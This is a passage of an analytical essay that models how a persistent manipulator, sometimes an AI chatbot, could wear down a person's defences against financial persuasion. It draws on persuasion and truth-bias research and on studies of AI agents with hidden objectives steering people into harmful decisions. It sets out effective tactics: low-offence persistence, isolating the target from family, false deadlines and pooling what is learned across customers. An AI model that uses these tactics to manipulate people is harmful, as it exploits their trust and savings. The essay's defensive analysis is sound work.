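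The experiment supports the claim that needing only one success is an advantage for people who understand the rules and are dividing a budget. The students weren't trying to change one another's minds. Every defender knew there were exactly four boxes, all identical, and nothing a player learned about an opponent in one round could help in the next. Ruth, by contrast, doesn't know how many ways the adviser has to influence her, and he will write to her again tomorrow, when he could use what he learned today.

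### When failure can end the conversation

When an attacker can try repeatedly, the consequences of failure also matter, and these contests leave them out. The next two calculations are simple illustrations that nobody has fitted to real persuasion.

Suppose that every message from the adviser works with probability q. If it fails, Ruth ends all contact with probability d, and otherwise he tries again. Each message therefore has three possible outcomes. He succeeds with probability q, loses her for good with probability (1 − q)d, or gets another attempt with probability (1 − q)(1 − d). Adding up his chances of success on the first message, the second, the third and so on gives a total of

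q / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − d)).

If Ruth never leaves, d is zero and he is certain to succeed eventually. The table shows how quickly this changes when each message has a 5% chance of working.

| Chance that a failure ends contact | Average number of messages | Adviser's total chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 84% |
| 10% | 7 | 34% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |

Lohn's basic equation takes the number of attempts as given, but here that number depends on how Ruth reacts. An adviser willing to write a thousand messages gets to send only about seven if each failure has a 10% chance of ending contact.

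When both probabilities are small, his total chance is roughly q/(q + d), so he does best with the tactic that has the highest ratio of q to d, which may not be the one that works most often. A blunt tactic that works 10% of the time and drives Ruth away 30% of the time when it fails gives him a total chance of 27%. A gentle one that works only 2% of the time, but drives her away 0.5% of the time when it fails, gives him 80%. If a mind works like this, a persistent persuader who rarely gives offence can be more dangerous than one who is more likely to succeed on any single attempt.

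In the formula, Ruth's patience never changes and her departure is permanent. A real person may put up with three clumsy messages and lose her temper at the fourth, or block someone in March and answer him in June. If the adviser can come back under another name, ending the conversation only delays him while he introduces himself again.

### When each failure lowers the next chance

Ruth might stay in contact but become harder to persuade. Let the chance of success be q₁ for the first message, q₂ for the second, and so on, where each is the chance that the message works given that all the earlier ones failed. The adviser never succeeds if every message fails, which happens with probability

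(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

Suppose no single message is certain to work. By a standard mathematical result, this product then shrinks to zero only if the chances q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … add up to infinity. If their sum is finite, the target has some chance of holding out forever.

Suppose that the adviser's first message has a 5% chance of working and each failure reduces the next chance by a fifth, to 4%, then 3.2%, and so on. Even with unlimited messages, these chances add up to 25%, and his chance of at least one success is about 22%. His first ten messages alone give him about a 20% chance. If each message had a 5% chance, he would pass 22% at the fifth message and approach certainty as he sent more.

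If the attacker's chance of success declines more slowly, he can be certain to win eventually, but not within any useful period. Suppose his chance starts at 5% and falls to a half of that at the second message, a third at the third and a quarter at the fourth. The chances add up to infinity, so he is certain to succeed eventually, but the probability that he has done so is only 31% after a thousand messages and 51% after a million.

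The conclusion also depends heavily on whether the chance keeps falling. If Ruth's suspicion lowers it to 1% and no further, an adviser who persists eventually succeeds, with a 63% chance of at least one success in the next hundred messages. The same could happen if he waits a month between attempts and her suspicion wears off. An adviser who can hide his failures, for example by presenting each attempt as honest advice that she was free to decline, may not lower his chances at all. The two calculations only show why the effect of failed attempts matters, and its size in real people has to be measured.

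### Attackers who learn which layers are broken

In the calculations so far, the adviser starts each attempt from the beginning, but most persuaders don't. Once Ruth accepts that the adviser is qualified, he can stop proving it and work on her doubts about the fund.

Lohn models computer intruders who make this kind of progress. Suppose each attempt on a layer succeeds with probability p. The attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before he breaks the layer, or 19 times if p is 5%. The layer then stays broken for him, so he can move on to the next. Breaking n layers takes about n(1 − p)/p failures, or 285 for fifteen layers. An attacker who couldn't learn would have to beat all fifteen layers in the same attempt. He would need about 3 × 10^19 attempts, because the difficulties of the layers would be multiplied instead of added.

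So layers protect much less well against an attacker who learns, unless somebody is watching. Lohn assumes that each attempt carries a probability d of detection, and that detection ends the campaign and lets the defender repair everything. If d is 5%, the chance of getting through 285 failures unnoticed is less than one in two million. Lohn then asks how many separate attackers a defender could face, and finds that a workable defence has to satisfy

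nd/p − ln(N) > 1,

where N is now the number of attackers and ln is the natural logarithm. In practice the left side should be greater than 1 by more than a few. The condition assumes that p and d are both small. Because only the logarithm of N appears, a tenfold increase in attackers adds just 2.3 to what the defender needs. In Lohn's example, 15 layers face 100,000 attackers, with p and d both at 5%. The left side is 15 − 11.5 = 3.5, and Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%.

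That figure is too optimistic because the calculation gives every attacker the average number of failures, when some will be lucky and need far fewer. The formula for ending contact applies here, since an attacker facing one layer either breaks it or is caught first. If p and d are both 5%, he breaks it before being caught 51% of the time. About one attacker in 22,000 would get through all fifteen layers, so a group of 100,000 would almost certainly include one who succeeds. Reducing the risk that any of them succeeds to below 5% would take 22 layers. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since seven is a small number of layers to add against 100,000 attackers.

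For Ruth, who faces only one, the result in the model depends heavily on whether a layer recovers after the adviser gets past it. Suppose she has four layers that each fail 30% of the time, and every failed attempt has a 5% chance of ending contact. If the adviser has to get past all four layers with a single message, his total chance of success across all his attempts is 14%. If each layer stays broken once he has got past it, his chance is 64%. Raising the chance that a failed attempt ends contact to 30% lowers that 64% to 12%.

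The idea that a broken layer stays broken is plausible for trust, which can carry over from one conversation to the next, but less so for attention or tiredness, which change from day to day. The assumption about repair is less plausible for a mind. After a break-in, a company can read its logs, reset its passwords and fix the software that let the intruder in. If Ruth catches the adviser in a lie, she may not remember which of her opinions about pensions came from him. Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. A company running one chatbot for a million customers has no such reason to avoid using what it learns from one customer on the others.

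Lohn also measures delay in time instead of attempts. If the defender discovers intruders at a steady rate λ, and each of n layers takes time τ to beat, the attacker beats them all undiscovered with probability e^(−λτn). This probability changes a great deal if only one side gets faster, but stays the same if both speed up by the same factor, although a faster attacker can fit in more campaigns.

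Suppose Ruth talks about money once a week on average with someone who would see through the adviser, and the adviser needs two days to get past each of her four layers. He has a 32% chance of finishing before he is discovered. A chatbot working ten times as fast would have an 89% chance if those conversations stayed weekly. If each step took a week, perhaps because Ruth always waits that long before replying, the adviser's chance would fall to about 2%. Lohn points out that defenders can slow things down on purpose, for example by requiring a person's approval before a risky action, and that attackers often choose to go slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

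### When both sides invest more

Each of these models describes a contest at one level of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study what happens as both sides invest more, using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both, further investment by the two sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

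An attacker who needs only one flaw can lose his advantage when both sides search very thoroughly, even if the defender is no better at finding flaws than he is. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws and that each side, searching independently, finds any given flaw with the same probability f. The defender repairs every flaw she finds, so the attacker needs one that he has found and she has missed. For any one flaw, this happens with probability f(1 − f). The attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw he can use is 18% when f is 1%, 85% when f is 10%, and more than 99% when f is 50%. It falls to 18% when f is 99%, and to 2% when f is 99.9%, because the defender has already repaired almost everything he finds.

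*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that such effects may help us understand uses of AI that mainly scale up existing capabilities. If manipulation followed the same pattern, better AI on both sides could leave people worse off for some time and then better off.

For that to happen to Ruth, the number of levers that work on her would have to be limited, and someone on her side would have to search for them about as hard as the adviser does. She would also have to disable the levers they found, which is much harder than deleting a faulty line of code. Ruth may know that she is susceptible to flattery and still enjoy the next compliment.

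## What must a manipulative message get past in a human mind?

The social psychologist William McGuire described persuasion as a series of stages. In a common short version, a person has to be exposed to a message, attend to it, understand it, yield to it (accept what it says), retain the new opinion and act on it. The Communication Initiative, a development communication network, credits him with a longer version of twelve steps. The persuader needs every stage to succeed, so any stage that is likely to fail helps the target.

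The table follows one of the adviser's emails to Ruth, with invented figures.

| Stage | What has to happen | Chance, once the earlier stages have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The email reaches her inbox and not her spam folder | 90% |
| Attention | She reads it | 80% |
| Comprehension | She understands what he wants her to do | 75% |
| Yielding | She accepts that she should do it | 20% |
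| Retention | She still thinks so the next morning | 70% |
| Action | She makes the transfer | 50% |

Multiplying these gives 3.8%, or about one email in 26. Even if the adviser found an argument Ruth could not resist, raising her chance of yielding to 100%, the email would still work less than one time in five.

Each figure applies to messages that have passed the earlier stages, so multiplying the figures is correct whether or not the stages are independent. But the product may be wrong if researchers measure each stage separately, on different days or in different people, and then multiply the results as if they came from one chain.

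McGuire's best-known point is that a trait can make one stage of persuasion less likely to succeed and another more likely. Clever people may be less likely to yield to a complicated sales pitch, but they are more likely to understand it. Suppose three readers, ordered from least to most clever, understand the pitch 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, and yield 60%, 40% and 15% of the time when they understand it. The pitch persuades them 18%, 24% and 13.5% of the time, so the middle reader is most at risk. If the pitch is so simple that everyone understands it, only yielding matters, and the least clever reader is most at risk.

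McGuire reasoned in the same way about speech and writing. People generally understand written messages better, yet most comparisons found spoken ones more persuasive. He inferred that speech must increase yielding enough to outweigh the loss of comprehension. If so, the adviser might be more likely to persuade Ruth by telephone, even if she followed less of what he said.

The evidence for some of the chain is weak. Early reviews of the research found little sign that people who remember more of a message's arguments are more persuaded by it. Ruth could forget every figure in the email and still think the fund is safe. The stages can also come in a different order. A paper for advertising planners, *marketing communication hierarchy effects*, describes cases in which people act first and change their attitude afterwards, and others in which they buy something with little thought and form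 a conviction about it later. If the adviser persuades Ruth to try the fund with £50, she may come to believe in it because she owns some.

The stages also don't all protect her in the same sense. A spam folder or a wandering mind can stop a warning from her bank as easily as a message from the adviser. She judges whether a message deserves belief only at the yielding stage.

### Judging the speaker and the claim

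Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. The mechanisms fall into two groups, those that judge the source of a message and those that judge its content. Mercier, a co-author, later argued more broadly that people are not naturally gullible.

A reliable source must have genuine information (competence) and intend to share it (benevolence). Both depend on the subject and the occasion. The paper's example is Joan, whom you can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Keeping track of this takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very quickly. In a study by Willis and Todorov that the paper describes, people rated faces for trustworthiness after seeing them for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. The correlation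 between the two sets of ratings was 0.73, which shows that people judge trustworthiness early but doesn't show whether their judgements are accurate.

People are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour. Sperber and colleagues cite research in which even trained people found this hard and adults struggled to tell when three-year-olds were lying. Ruth is unlikely to tell from the adviser's tone of voice that he is lying.

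The other check compares a claim with what the listener already believes. People call up related beliefs to understand a sentence, and according to Sperber and colleagues, this can expose a contradiction with little extra effort. Suppose the adviser promises 12% a year without risk, and Ruth believes that high returns always carry risk. If she thinks him unreliable, she can reject the promise. If she considers him an expert and isn't sure of her own belief, she may correct the belief instead. If she is confident in both his expertise and her belief, she has to give up one of them, and deciding which usually takes conscious thought.

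This check covers only the few beliefs the message brings to mind, and a persuader can influence which ones. In another of the paper's examples, Barbara wants Andy to believe that their friend Steve has a girlfriend. She expects him to doubt it, so she mentions only that Steve has been visiting New York a lot and lets Andy work out the rest. An honest speaker uses this method to help a cautious listener see the evidence, but the adviser can also use it by reminding Ruth of the two true facts that favour the fund and leaving out the ten that don't.

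### Does understanding a message mean believing it?

Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, gives vigilance a smaller role. It holds that people presume others are honest and usually don't consider deception until something prompts them to. A prompt might be an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or a warning from someone else. Because most communication is honest, the presumption usually serves people well.

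Sperber and colleagues argue, against theories of default trust, that people must already be somewhat vigilant to recognise a reason for suspicion. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to collide with them, but they also watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing. Both views expect Ruth to become suspicious if something is visibly wrong, but they differ over how much checking happens before that. This difference matters when the adviser makes no obvious mistakes.

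Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested Spinoza's stronger claim that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. They compared the mind to a library that labels only its fiction, so an unread novel has no label and looks like fact. On Descartes's rival view, the library labels both fiction and fact, so a missing label shows that a book hasn't been read.

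In their experiment, 35 students were told they were learning Hopi words. They saw 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", using invented words, and most were followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. If rejecting a statement takes an extra step, the interruption should harm memory for false statements only.

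That is roughly what happened. Without interruption, students correctly identified 55% of the true statements and 55% of the false ones. With it, they identified 58% of the true statements but only 35% of the false ones. The share of false statements they mistook for true rose from 21% to 33%. However, each student saw only two interrupted false statements, and this rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

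In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone gave participants a task with more serious consequences, recommending prison sentences after reading crime reports. Participants knew that statements printed in red were false. Some also had to search for the digit 5 in numbers that crawled across the screen. According to the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, those who weren't searching recommended an average of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Those who were searching recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse.

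Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) later found no automatic acceptance of statements when it was informative to learn that they were false. For example, a good deal may follow from learning that someone is not a good father, while nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor. In a second experiment, people recognised words implied by a statement faster if they had been told it was true than if they had been told it was false or told nothing about whether it was true. This suggests that people can understand a statement without deciding whether it is true.

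*Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) was a preregistered repeat of the Hopi experiment that also varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to take as false from the start. An earlier conference poster, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (2019), reported that the bias reversed for such statements. These results fit the idea that people compare a claim with their beliefs while they are still understanding it. They also suggest that the adviser is more likely to persuade Ruth with modest claims than with a promise to double her money by June.

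For Ruth, however, the most worrying challenge to Gilbert is the opposite finding, that false statements influence people even when they pay full attention. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) played crime reports to 74 students and told them that one of the two speakers would give false information. Half the students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir*. Both groups judged a criminal more harshly when the false statements made his crime look worse, by 0.57 standard deviations with full attention and 0.48 with distraction. The difference was not significant, so full attention was no protection. In a further experiment, the bias was weaker when the statements came as a list instead of a story. The Hopi experiment used unconnected sentences, so it may understate the effect of a well-told story.

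*Is justice blind or myopic?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2020) tested mock jurors and real judges, and found that neither professional experience nor being accountable for a judgement reduced the bias. *The Achilles' heel of the truth bias?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2024) found that money did. In that study, 72 volunteers listened to similar reports. Those without a bonus judged the criminal whose report contained false aggravating details 0.74 points more severely than the other criminal, on scales of seven to ten points. The difference disappeared among those promised an extra €5 per report for a fair sentence.

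In an online experiment with 284 people, high stakes helped only if they were already high when people took in the false information. Raising them afterwards did not undo the belief. Ruth has £40,000 at stake, but a patient adviser need not mention the money for the first month. In that time she may absorb a dozen small claims about pensions and inflation, because nothing seems to depend on them.

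### What the common defences cost

Ruth also has defences that don't require her to judge each claim. She can end the conversation, but she would then miss whatever the other person could honestly have offered her.

Suppose one stranger in ten who contacts her has an honest offer worth £1,000 to her, and each of the others has a 5% chance of talking her out of £40,000. If she ignores them all, she gives up an average of £100 per stranger and saves £1,800. If she also ignores her friends, of whom 99 in 100 are honest, then with the same stakes she gives up £990 per friend and saves £20. It therefore makes sense for her to ignore strangers but not friends, which gives the adviser a strong reason to become a friend.

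Delay is easier. It gives Ruth time to check the message and lets any sense of urgency fade. But some genuine offers expire, and a persuader can exploit this by inventing deadlines. The experiment on stakes suggests another weakness. If Ruth formed a mistaken belief about pensions when she read the message, she may still hold it after sleeping on it. Delay works best if she uses the time to look something up or ask someone.

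In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) defends a less obvious rule, which is that being unable to refute an argument is not enough reason to act on it. A friend had complained to him that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they would not accept the conclusion of a valid argument if they disliked it. Alexander thinks the applicants may have a point. He had read unorthodox histories of the ancient world and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he didn't know well, feeling convinced by an argument was very weak evidence that it was right.

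The better the adviser is at arguing for bad funds, the less Ruth should be swayed by a case she can't answer. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the fund is right for her, and that he could make an unanswerable case for a good fund 90% of the time. If he could do so for a bad fund only 10% of the time, hearing such a case should raise her estimate to 50%. If he could do so for a bad fund 80% of the time, her estimate should rise only to 11%.

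The rule has a serious drawback, because true but surprising conclusions also come with arguments that a layperson can't refute. If Ruth's savings really were losing value in the bank, an honest adviser could not persuade her of it by reasoning. Someone who always followed the rule could learn very little from people who knew more than they did. The rule also protects her from less than leaving does, since it covers arguments but not flattery, or a £50 trial that she agrees to out of politeness.

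### When the layers fail together

Three layers that each fail 30% of the time let through 2.7% of attempts if they fail independently, but 30% if they always fail together. Most real cases probably lie between the two.

Suppose that one cause disables every layer on a certain share of messages, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer's overall failure rate is held at 30%, so if the shared cause is present in 20% of messages, each layer fails on 12.5% of the other messages. The table compares three layers with six.

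| How often one cause disables every layer | Three layers let through | Six layers let through |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| 5% of messages | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 10% of messages | 11% | 10% |
| 20% of messages | 20% | 20% |
| 30% of messages | 30% | 30% |

Testing each layer on its own would give the same 30% in every row. Doubling the number of layers reduces the risk almost fortyfold in the first row and hardly at all in the last three. Ruth may therefore gain more from removing a shared cause than from adding another habit of checking.

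Misplaced trust is the strongest candidate for such a cause, because the two checks at the yielding stage are connected. Sperber and colleagues argue that when a claim contradicts what a listener believes, she decides whether to reject the claim or revise her belief partly by how much she trusts the speaker. Once Ruth takes the adviser for an expert, her doubts about a risk-free 12% can lead her to revise what she believes about risk. This is an inference from a theory of how people revise their beliefs, and it leaves open how large the effect is in a long relationship. The theory also implies that Ruth can lose trust in the adviser if a claim contradicts something she is sure of.

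Distrust appears to be only a partial remedy. In the crime-report experiments, people knew which speaker was unreliable and were still influenced by what that speaker said. Even if Ruth correctly decides that the adviser is a salesman, she may go on using his figures.

The evidence on distraction conflicts. In Gilbert's experiments, distraction made people worse at rejecting what they knew to be false, and *Belief*, a defence of the Spinozan view, adds that people draw further conclusions from information they accepted under mental load. In the 2018 experiments by Pantazi and colleagues, distraction made no difference. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, a study of fact-checks, points to a second layer of defence that distraction might disable. A short correction of an unfamiliar claim reduced later belief in it among people who read the correction with full attention.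 People who were doing another mental task at the time believed the claim as much as those who had never seen the correction. So a busy Ruth might both fail to reject a false claim and fail to benefit from a correction. Researchers would have to measure both failures in the same people to establish a common cause.

Distraction can also protect her by making a message harder to understand. If it cuts her chance of understanding an email from 75% to 40% and raises her chance of yielding once she understands it from 20% to 30%, her overall chance of yielding falls from 15% to 12%. Distracting her helps the adviser only if his message is simple enough for her to understand while distracted.

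The evidence that fatigue lowers people's defences is weaker. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, a 2026 paper, uses Gilbert's model to suggest that mental load, stress or time pressure could interrupt checking and leave people believing what they have just read. But Gilbert's students were interrupted only for a moment, not worn down over weeks, and Mercier predicts the opposite, that tired people reject more. Both predictions could be right in different situations. A tired Ruth might ignore a new proposal but give way on one she has already refused ten times.

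Isolation disables the defences that involve other people. In *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer describes a movement that did not welcome dissenters, and whose officially public meetings were hard for even a neutral observer to enter. He suggests that people in such circumstances abandon their usual vigilance. This is a commentator's interpretation of one case, and people who already agree may also seek each other out. Still, if Ruth stopped talking to her sister, she would lose someone who would question the figures, notice a change in her opinions and tell her to wait. Unlike tiredness, isolation is something the adviser can cause himself, for instance by telling her that her family only want to inherit the money.

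## Does resisting one lever predict resisting the next?

If every person yields to each of twenty levers 5% of the time, and the levers are independent, a persuader who tries them all succeeds 64% of the time. Suppose instead that half of all people resist everything, and the other half yield to each lever 10% of the time. Each lever still works 5% of the time overall. But a persuader who tries all twenty now succeeds 88% of the time with the susceptible half (1 − 0.9^20) and never with the resistant half, so he succeeds 44% of the time overall. Even an unlimited supply of levers could not raise that above 50%.

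The populations differ in whether yielding to one lever predicts yielding to another. In the second, anyone who yields to flattery must belong to the susceptible half, so their chance of also yielding to false urgency is 10%, twice the average. Both levers work on 0.5% of people, against 0.25% if the two responses were independent. The correlation between them is about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the same people always yield to both. Here that correlation lowers the persuader's chance by 20 percentage points, although many researchers would dismiss one so small.

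At first the adviser has no idea which half Ruth belongs to. After twenty different levers have failed, there is an 89% chance that she belongs to the resistant half, and the chance that the next lever works has dropped from 5% to 1.1%. The chance falls even though her defences haven't changed, because the adviser now knows more about them. If he has other clients, he would do better to spend his time on them.

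### Is there a persuadable type?

Psychologists at Yale looked for a general trait of this kind in the 1950s. *An Overview of Persuasibility Research* describes "persuasibility factors", predispositions that make people responsive to one or another form of social influence. Researchers on attitude change, group dynamics, psychotherapy and hypnosis had all identified a few of the same factors. Irving Janis and Peter Field examined whether people who changed their opinions after one message also changed them after others, and the Yale group reported consistent differences between individuals. Consistency across messages is only indirect evidence about levers, because someone who gives way to written arguments on any topic may still be hard to flatter.

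In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) divide persuadability into more parts. They developed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a questionnaire, mainly to study why people fall for scams. Its second version has 54 questions in ten subscales, some of which correspond fairly closely to levers. For example, people who score high on need for consistency may be easier to persuade once they have made a first commitment, and the social influence subscale measures how far people are swayed by others. The other subscales cover traits such as self-control, sensation seeking and need for cognition, a tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking.

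Modic and colleagues tested the scale first on 779 paid online workers, most of them born in India or the United States, and then on 6,609 people who had volunteered through a BBC website. In the first sample, the whole scale had a reliability of about 0.95, where 1 would mean no random error in the scores. A long questionnaire can be reliable even when its questions have little in common, so this is not strong evidence of a single trait. With 54 questions, a reliability of 0.95 implies an average correlation of only about 0.25 between questions. In the BBC sample, the reliability was 0.82, which implies an average correlation of about 0.08.

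The subscales were not closely related either. Modic and colleagues checked 55 correlations among their predictors in the BBC sample, and only five were above 0.30. Nearly all the rest were statistically significant, but with thousands of respondents even a very weak relationship usually is.

Scores on the scale were also only weakly related to being deceived. Respondents said which of ten common frauds they had come across in the previous three years and how believable each had seemed. Their overall scores correlated at 0.25 with these believability ratings. About 42% had responded to at least one fraud, and 22% had lost something to one. When Modic and colleagues tested all ten subscales together, eight were statistically significant predictors of finding a fraud believable. Five predicted responding to one, after allowing for how believable it had seemed. Only one, the need to be unique,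 predicted losing something, after allowing for both believability and response.

So these traits may matter more for whether Ruth takes the adviser's first message seriously than for whether she sends him money. The evidence for this is limited, because people were recalling frauds from up to three years earlier, and someone who had lost money may remember the offer as more believable than it seemed at the time. The questionnaire also measures how people describe themselves, rather than testing whether those who give way to flattery also give way to a false deadline.

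In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared scores on the scale with people's behaviour. In three of their experiments, undergraduates at an American university discussed questions about physics, logic, probability and general knowledge with an AI model that argued for an answer it had been assigned. Within each experiment, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. Across the three experiments combined, a student who scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average student and one in the top sixth) was 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded.

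Need for cognition accounted for most of this. Students who said they liked thinking hard were harder to persuade, again by 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation. It was the only subscale that remained statistically significant after correcting for having tested ten of them. Without that correction, ten independent tests of subscales that predict nothing, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Need for cognition passed the corrected threshold for the change in students' confidence, but narrowly missed it for whether they switched to the AI's answer.

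Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more of the questions correctly beforehand, but they were no harder to persuade about it. Jones and colleagues suggest that willingness to think about an argument may protect people better than knowledge of the subject. If so, that willingness could protect them against many misleading arguments. But the questions had right answers that students could try to reason out, so the result doesn't show that Ruth's love of crosswords would help her against an adviser who made her feel guilty. The students also completed the scale after the conversations, and having just been talked out of an answer might have affected how they described themselves.

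### Biases that rarely go together

Many levers work by exploiting a cognitive bias, which is a systematic error in judgement. The adviser could tell Ruth about a fund that earned 20% last year, so that his promised 12% seems modest. This uses anchoring, the tendency for the first figure people hear to influence their later estimates. If she has already put in £50, he could use the sunk cost effect, which leads people to continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. Psychologists have tested whether people who are prone to one bias are also prone to others.

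Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov, in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, tested 243 undergraduates for seven biases, including anchoring and the sunk-cost effect, and for intelligence. According to Teovanović's 2016 summary of the same title, the correlations between the biases were all below 0.25. The biases formed two loose groups, separate from intelligence and from an interest in ideas and thinking, but most of the reliable variation in scores for each bias was unique to that bias. Knowing that Ruth is easily anchored would therefore not help much in predicting whether she would keep spending on a failing project because of what she had already spent.

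Low correlations can also be produced by poor tests. If a test ranks people partly at random, its results can't line up well with those of any other test, however closely the underlying traits are related. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second).

Suppose susceptibility to flattery and susceptibility to urgency have a true correlation of 0.60, and each test has a reliability of 0.30. The observed correlation would be only 0.18. A researcher who took that figure at face value would think the two levers were nearly independent, and would overestimate how many separate chances the adviser had. The problem is worst when an experiment tries each lever on each person only once, because a single response can depend on whether the person was hungry or misread the question.

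Teovanović and his colleagues reduced this problem by using dozens of questions per bias on average, and their tests all had reliabilities above 0.70. The observed correlations were at most 0.25, and dividing that by 0.70 gives a true correlation of at most about 0.36. Measurement error therefore explains some of the apparent independence but not most of it. With 243 students, sampling error also gives an observed correlation of 0.25 a margin of about 0.12 in either direction.

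Other researchers have had more trouble with reliability. Nitsch et al. (2022) found that measurements of rationality had low reliability, and replicated this in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* reviewed 108 studies of 41 biases that measured both individual differences and reliability, and concluded that some of those biases still lacked a reliable measure. For these biases, a low correlation with another bias is poor evidence that the two are separate.

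Later studies with different sets of tasks have also found no single strong trait behind all the biases. In *Individual differences in decision-making*, Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle combined six tasks from an established test of decision-making competence with four other bias tasks, taking care to measure all ten reliably. The six established tasks could reasonably be added up into one general score, but once the other four were included, two factors described the results better than one. Berthet and colleagues interpret the two factors as gaps in people's knowledge of how to reason and harmful ideas they have picked up.

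Ceschi et al. (2019), in *Dimensions of Decision Making*, tested 289 people on 17 biases and found three dimensions. They note that most earlier studies combined a few bias tasks with intelligence tests, and suspect that the resulting groupings reflected researchers' theories more than evidence. The number of factors is probably a poor guide to the number of levers, because a factor captures only what several biases share. Seven biases that fall under two factors can still give an attacker more than two separate chances.

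Even a single bias may have several parts. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Teovanović and Berthet (2024), in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, found that biases in searching for information, weighing evidence and recalling it were relatively independent of one another. The correlations between them were fair, but too low to indicate a reliable general tendency towards confirmation bias. Ruth might look up only favourable reviews of the fund, yet give proper weight to an unfavourable one her sister sends her.

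Together these studies count against the idea that people are either gullible or not. They are weaker evidence about manipulation, because a bias test involves no manipulator. A student who gives a biased answer loses nothing and has no reason to wonder about anyone's motives. A small bias may also never be enough to change a major decision.

### Levers used together

The adviser can combine levers, for example by praising Ruth's judgement and inventing a deadline in the same email. Suppose flattery and urgency each work on 5% of people, neither changes the effect of the other, and nobody would send money without some persuasion. If yielding to one is independent of yielding to the other, an email containing both works on 9.75% of people. If the same people yield to both, it works on only 5%.

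The levers might also interact. Flattery could make Ruth like the adviser enough to believe his deadline, and the combination might then work on more than 9.75% of people. Or the deadline could make her see the compliment as part of a sales pitch, so that the combination works on fewer people than either lever alone. If the combination does worse than expected, the second lever may have reached no new people, or it may have reached some and put others off.

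To measure this, researchers would need to compare four groups: one that receives neither lever, one that receives only flattery, one that receives only urgency, and one that receives both. With success rates this low, they would need about 470 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 9.75%. Detecting a smaller effect from a second lever would take larger groups.

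Experiments with AI persuaders have mostly compared whole strategies instead of adding one lever at a time. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Sabour and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without explicit instructions about which manipulative tactics to use. The company behind a dishonest chatbot may therefore need to give it only a goal, not a list of levers. That removes one practical limit on how many levers a persuader has available, but it doesn't show how much each extra lever adds.

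Overlap between levers could explain why Akbulut and colleagues found no significant gain in persuasion about public policy when their model used more manipulative cues. Another possible explanation is that the extra cues put some people off. However, Smith and colleagues cite research suggesting that small manipulative cues can build up over repeated exchanges. These findings could both be right if timing matters. For example, a tenth compliment in one afternoon may add nothing, but a stranger who gives one compliment a week for ten weeks may become a friend.

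### How many separate levers?

Smith and colleagues worked from a list of 17 manipulative tactics, and the inventory of biases has 41 entries. If many of the entries in either list work on the same people, the length of the list overstates a persuader's chances. A useful way to allow for this overlap is to estimate how many independent levers would give the same overall chance of success.

The table does this for twenty levers. It assumes that each lever works on the 5% of people who are most susceptible to it, that susceptibility follows a bell curve, and that the correlation between susceptibilities is the same for every pair of levers.

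| Correlation between susceptibilities | Chance that at least one of 20 levers works | Equivalent number of independent levers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 20 |
| 0.25 | 47% | 12 or 13 |
| 0.36 | 41% | 10 |
| 0.60 | 29% | 7 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 |

If levers are related about as closely as the biases that Teovanović and his colleagues tested, twenty of them are equivalent to at least ten independent ones, and possibly many more, because 0.36 is an upper limit for those biases. On this evidence, overlap reduces the adviser's advantage but doesn't come close to removing it. Ruth's chance of losing £40,000 would fall from 64% to 41%, which is still too high for her to count on keeping the money.

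These correlations are between underlying susceptibilities, and they are larger than the correlations between the outcomes of single attempts. In the third row of the table, for example, yielding to one lever correlates with yielding to another at only about 0.13. An experiment that tried two levers once each on the same people might therefore find almost no relationship, even if the overlap was large enough to halve the effective number of levers.

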